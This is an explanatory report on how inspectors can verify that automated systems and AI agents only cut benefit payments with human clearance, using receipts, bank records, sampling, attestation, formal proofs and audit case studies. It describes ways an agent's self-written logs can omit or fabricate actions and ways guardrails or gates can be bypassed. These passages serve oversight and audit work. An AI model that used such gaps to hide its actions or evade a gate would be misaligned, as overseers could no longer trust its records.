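Suppose 41,583 falls in payment have a receipt and 17 do not. Nine of the 17 turn out to be payments that the bank returned because the claimants had closed their accounts. The other eight are cuts that nobody cleared, so the agency's claim is false.

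An inspector could use the payment system's own history to catch a faulty AI system or a forgotten batch job, but the agency's technicians may be able to edit that history. They can't edit the bank's files, but those files don't show why a payment fell, so the inspector needs both.

AI agents often have no equivalent of the bank. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents, and in all of them the program that drives the agent was the only writer of the agent's record. Human and AI readers could often name a fault from such a record, but the best noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. Zhao cites a test from the same project with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the program's own log revealed none, while a log kept outside the program revealed all 28.

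Matching also fails when the records lack detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording that an action happened and recording enough to reconstruct it. If the payment system logs "award 20417 changed" without the amounts, the inspector can't match the entry to a clearance to change the award from £140 to £100.

The party that receives an agent's request can also sign the receipts, as *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes. This stops the agent's operator from inventing receipts, but someone who requests all the receipts from a log still can't tell whether any are missing. One remedy is to send each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding it would require all the log operators to collude.

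### What a sample can show

Auditors often check a sample instead of the whole year. If the inspector picks 300 cuts at random and finds a valid clearance for each, the true share of uncleared cuts could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which for the agency is 416 cuts a year. When a sample has no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

Sampling detects large abuses more reliably than small ones. If managers had let 3,000 uncleared cuts through in one weekend, about 7% of the year's total, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include some. If a batch job had made only 40 uncleared cuts, the same sample would have a 25% chance of including at least one. The inspector would have to check about 3,000 cuts to raise that chance to 95%.

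He must also draw the sample from the payments. A sample of receipts can never include a missing one.

Since a program can match all 41,600 cuts, the inspector should keep sampling for work that needs a person, such as reading case files.

### Why the match needs a list of credentials

A perfect match means that every cut on the inspector's list had a clearance, but the list may not include every cut. Suppose the agency also pays crisis grants onto prepaid cards through another supplier. If a program lowered those grants, those cuts would not appear in the bank's files. To find such routes, the inspector needs an inventory of every account, key and program that can lower a payment in any system.

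The inventory also shows whether the gate prevented uncleared cuts or nobody happened to make any. If a support technician's account could have bypassed the gate and lowered payments all year, but nobody used it that way, the match will still find no uncleared cuts. The agency can then say that it made none, but not that its gate would have stopped one.

The inspector needs the history of permission changes as well as a list of accounts and their permissions on the day of the inspection, because an administrator could have created an account and deleted it before then. The inspector should export the history from the database personally, and can trust it more if the database sends a copy of each change to another organisation as it happens.

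### Estimating actions that no log recorded

Some systems keep no complete list of what an agent did. If several incomplete logs exist, an outsider can use their overlap to estimate how many actions none of them recorded, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose one log has 900 actions, another has 800, and 720 appear in both. The second log contains 80% of the actions in the first (720 of 900). If the two logs lose records independently, the second also contains about 80% of all actions, so its 800 entries imply a total of about 1,000. Together the logs contain 980 different actions, so about 20 are missing from both.

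In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested a method of this kind on a system while repeatedly killing and restarting its logging components. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. Another 23 runs failed integrity checks, and counting them as misses lowers the rate from 97% to 90%. The method depended on a record of what had actually changed by the end of each run. Without that record, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

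The estimate can also be badly wrong without any sign of it. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the end state. The interval barely widened, but it contained the true number only 19% of the time.

Numbering the gate's decisions and looking for gaps also has a weakness, because it can't detect actions that bypass the gate. When 5% of simulated actions bypassed the gateway, they received no numbers and so left no gaps, and the interval based on the numbering was almost always wrong. A batch job at the agency could likewise bypass a gate that numbers every decision it makes. Estimates help judge how much is missing from a careless operator's logs, but the agency's payment records allow a direct match, which is much stronger evidence.

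### Identifying the program that ran

The agency might show the inspector one gate and run another. To rule this out, it can run the gate in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system. The hardware can then produce an *attestation*, a signed statement that identifies the program inside. For one cut, the process would be:

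1. **Publish.** The agency publishes the gate's code. The inspector builds the program from it and computes its hash, say 3d88.
2. **Measure.** As the gate loads on the agency's machine, the hardware computes the hash of what it is loading.
3. **Decide.** The gate checks the proposed cut, and hashes the cut together with its answer.
4. **Sign.** The hardware signs a statement containing both hashes, using a key that the agency cannot extract.
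5. **Compare.** The inspector checks the signature against the hardware platform's published key. He compares the program's hash with 3d88, and recomputes the other hash from the cut and the answer.

If a technician had changed one line of code to let cuts through on Saturdays, the program's hash would no longer be 3d88.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. A *guardrail* is software that checks what an agent receives, writes or does. The researchers wanted to let a developer prove, without revealing the agent's private instructions, that a public guardrail had run. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100, and verification correctly failed every time.

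Running inside the protected environment made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Each attestation took about 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check. At one attestation per decision, the agency would use about 33 minutes of computing time a week to produce attestations for its 20,000 decisions. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that could otherwise have run the agent. Over a year, the machine would cost about $1,700, compared with $90 for the small server.

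### What attestation leaves open

All three kinds of tampering changed something that the attestation covers, but an attacker can also exploit the program's mistakes without changing any of those things. One guardrail that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and the attestation for a message it missed is as valid as any other. They warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

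The hash covers only what the hardware measured. In their design, the developer's agent loads after the measurement, and a flaw in the measured program could let the agent run commands inside the protected environment and skip the guardrail. At the agency, the measurement must include the clearance rule, the key that signs the list of reviewers, and the setting that makes the gate block decisions instead of only logging them. If the gate read that setting from an ordinary file after loading, someone could turn off blocking without changing the hash.

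An attested gate can also receive false payment records, and a batch job that writes directly to the database bypasses it. The agency can largely prevent this bypass by releasing the database's only working credential only to a program with the approved hash. The inspector then has evidence that the right gate ran and that other programs could not write to the database.

Attestation requires an outsider to trust other parties instead of the agency. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of attestation depends on the hardware's design, an up-to-date list of approved programs, and the manufacturer's system for signing statements. Jin and colleagues likewise had to trust Amazon.

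Some researchers want to attest what an agent does as well as which code it runs. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for shared supercomputers that attests whether an agent's actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. This comes closer than attesting code alone to showing an inspector whether the rule was enforced, but it covers only the actions that the system observes.

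### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. The agency's computer runs the gate and produces a proof that the gate's program gave the reported answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the private inputs. The agency could prove to the public that each of its 41,600 receipts has a valid signature from an enrolled caseworker, without identifying any claimant or caseworker.

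Producing such a proof takes much more computing than running the program. Jin and colleagues call this kind of proof "prohibitive" compared with trusted hardware when it is used to show how well an AI model performs, but they give no figure. A gate that compares two payments and checks a signature does far less arithmetic than a model, so the extra computing may be acceptable. The agency would have to measure it on its own gate before choosing.

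Rhodes and Kang point out that the proof shows only that a function ran correctly, not that anyone authorised the action or that its effect matched.

### Sending the gate cuts that it should refuse

The inspector can test the gate's behaviour with invented awards, like those planted to test the caseworkers. He should try at least these:

- a cut with no clearance
- a cut one penny larger than the caseworker approved
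- a clearance that has expired, or that the payment system has already used
- a signature from a caseworker who left in June
- a payment "suspended pending review"
- an uncleared cut from the batch job, the administrator's console and every other route in the credential inventory
- an uncleared cut while the part of the gate that makes decisions is offline

Testing a gate takes fewer repetitions than testing a caseworker, because the same program with the same facts normally gives the same answer. The risk is that the inspector won't think to test some kinds of cut. As with the cases planted among caseworkers' work, the tests should arrive unannounced through the ordinary channels, and only one or two people outside the gate's team should know about them.

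A test result also goes out of date when someone changes the gate. The inspector can use attestations to check for changes. If the gate that refused the test cuts in March had the hash 3d88, and every attestation from the year has the same hash, the inspector can apply the March result to the whole year.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof of the whole gate, like the solver that checks the agency's policy, can cover cases that no tester thought of. In *model checking*, engineers describe the gate as a set of states and permitted steps, and a program explores every state those steps can reach. If some sequence of steps leads to a cut that no human cleared, the program can report it.

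Model checking can also find gates that work individually but fail when combined. Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, checked 25 small programs that force Android apps to use a phone's resources properly. One released the media player when the user left an app, and another stopped playback. If the release came first, the stop command failed because the player was no longer available. The agency could create a similar conflict with two reasonable rules. If one holds each cut until the claimant's letter has gone out, and the other holds each letter until the cut has taken effect, neither the cut nor the letter will ever go ahead.

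The Android result relied on models of how apps and the media player behave, and every formal proof has such assumptions. Rhodes and Kang list seven for theirs:

| Assumption | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge signatures | Cryptographers |
| Nobody can make two records with the same hash | Cryptographers |
| One gateway makes the authoritative decision, and its key is safe | Inspector |
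| The recorder's key is safe | Inspector |
| The log includes every lasting change | Inspector, with the match and the credential inventory |
| The log declares every input that affected the result | Inspector, by examining the code |
| The recorder's clock never runs backwards | Inspector |

Five of the seven conditions are facts about the operator's machines and staff, so an inspector still has to visit. The proof makes the inspector's work more precise by listing what must be true.

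Schrock's models of the approval process leave out the link to the reviewer's security key, the list of reviewers and the log's checkpoints. A supplier that advertises "formally verified human approval" should be able to list what the model includes. It should also have evidence that the program in use matches the model, because a mistake in translating one into the other could leave the program without the properties that were verified.

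### An Australian benefits system that cancelled payments by itself

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which outsiders could reliably trace an agent's important actions to a person, confirm that the actions stayed within that person's instructions, and contest them. However, two investigations from 2025 examined whether people had made the decisions that the law reserved for them.

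Until April 2022, Australian officials had to reduce or cancel a job seeker's payment once they found that the person had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody changed the computer system, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

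The news agency AAP reported that 964 people lost their payments in this way between April 2022 and July 2024, when the department paused such cancellations. A further 45 people then had their payments cancelled automatically under another section of the law, before the department paused those cancellations too in September.

Simply matching cancellations to officials' entries would have missed the error, because an official had made an entry before each of the 964 cancellations. In each entry, the official had decided whether the person had an excuse, not whether to cancel. An inspector would have found the fault only by comparing what the official had decided with what the law required the official to decide. The 45 later cases are a reason to have the inventory of routes.

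The agencies' own quality checks did not find the error either. The Ombudsman, who has legal powers to investigate, learned of it from the department about five months after the pause. Deloitte reviewed the wider system and concluded in June 2025 that it could not give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. The Ombudsman published a second report that December, and DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

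### The audit of complaints at X

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The Act also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, and forbids platforms to take those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". An auditor checking this rule faces much the same problem as one checking a clearance rule, although here the human review comes after a post or account has been restricted.

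BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) rates the social network X as compliant with that rule. The auditors asked X's staff, then inspected records from its complaint system and found that a qualified employee had taken each decision. They list no other procedure for this rule, such as planted complaints or a comparison with records that X did not write. The published version also blacks out which records they inspected, so a reader cannot work out what rate of failure the test could have missed. (BDO's overall opinion was negative because it could not assess ten other requirements that the European Commission was investigating.)

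HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that processing times at TikTok and X were so uniform that they suggested large-scale automated decisions, which the platforms did not label as the law requires. HateAid and BDO could both be right, because HateAid was writing about content moderation in general and BDO about complaints. But HateAid's evidence came from users outside the company, so X could not choose it.

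### Who should do the checking

| Verifier | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Almost everything, every day | Reports to the people it checks |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The operator chooses and pays the auditor |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Few staff, and may learn of a problem late |
| Business partner, such as the bank | Its own records, and receipts it insists on | Knows only its own part of the process |
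| Affected person | Her own receipt and bank statement | Has only one case |

Internal auditors are best placed to run the match every night and follow up on new permissions, but people outside the agency should not rely much on their assurances.

Hired auditors are more independent, but the company they audit is their client. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative opinions in several areas. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X switched to BDO for the next round, while the other platforms kept their auditors. The switch doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI, but other audit firms could conclude that negative opinions might lose them a client. The audited company may also set the standard it is judged by. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms had defined their own benchmarks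 for compliance, and BDO's report makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements. The regulator should therefore choose the agency's auditor and approve the definition of an uncleared cut.

A bank, finance ministry or other business partner that carries out the payments can also refuse any cut that lacks a valid clearance, which the others usually can't. A company buying an AI system has similar influence before it signs the contract. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they can obtain it. If a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", buyers should ask which record the agent does not write.

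An affected person has little access, but her case alone can disprove an agency's claim that a caseworker clears every cut, if the agency cannot produce a receipt for hers. Claimants can also pool their cases. If 60 members of a claimants' association ask for receipts and all receive valid ones, up to 5% of cuts could still be uncleared, or more because the members are not a random sample.

The agency may reasonably want to keep some information secret, but that doesn't justify refusing a check. The match needs award numbers, dates and amounts, but no names or medical details. If the agency doesn't want to publish the gate's code, the regulator can examine it in private and publish the hash of the version it approved. The number of cases an auditor checked and how the auditor chose them should always be public, because nobody can interpret the result without that information.

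### A checklist, and what each kind of evidence supports

1. Write down the claim, the period, the records and what counts as a failure before looking at any data.
2. Get the reviewers' keys, the log's checkpoints and the payment files from someone other than the operator.
3. Check every receipt, and confirm that it approves the decision that the rule reserves for a person.
4. Match effects to receipts, and receipts to effects.
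5. List every account that can produce the effect, with the year's permission changes.
6. Compare the hash of the examined gate with the attestations for the whole period.
7. Send test cases by every route on the list.
8. Check the assumptions behind any formal proof against the system in use.
9. Report what remains undecidable, and which record would have settled it.

Few verifiers will manage all nine steps, so each should claim only as much as the evidence supports:

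| Evidence | Strongest claim about the agency |
|---|---|
| The agency's own editable log | The agency reports that caseworkers cleared these cuts |
| Valid receipts | An enrolled caseworker's key approved each of these exact cuts |
| Valid receipts for 300 cuts drawn at random from the bank's files | At 95% confidence, no more than about 1% of the year's cuts lacked a clearance |
| A full match with the bank's files | Every cut in those files had a clearance beforehand |
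| The match, plus the credential inventory and permission history | The same, and no account on record could have lowered a payment without the gate |
| Attestations for every decision that went through the gate | The gate with this exact code handled those decisions |
| Live tests of the attested gate | That gate refuses the kinds of uncleared cut that the inspector tried |
| A formal proof whose assumptions the inspector has checked | The gate, as modelled, lets no uncleared cut through |
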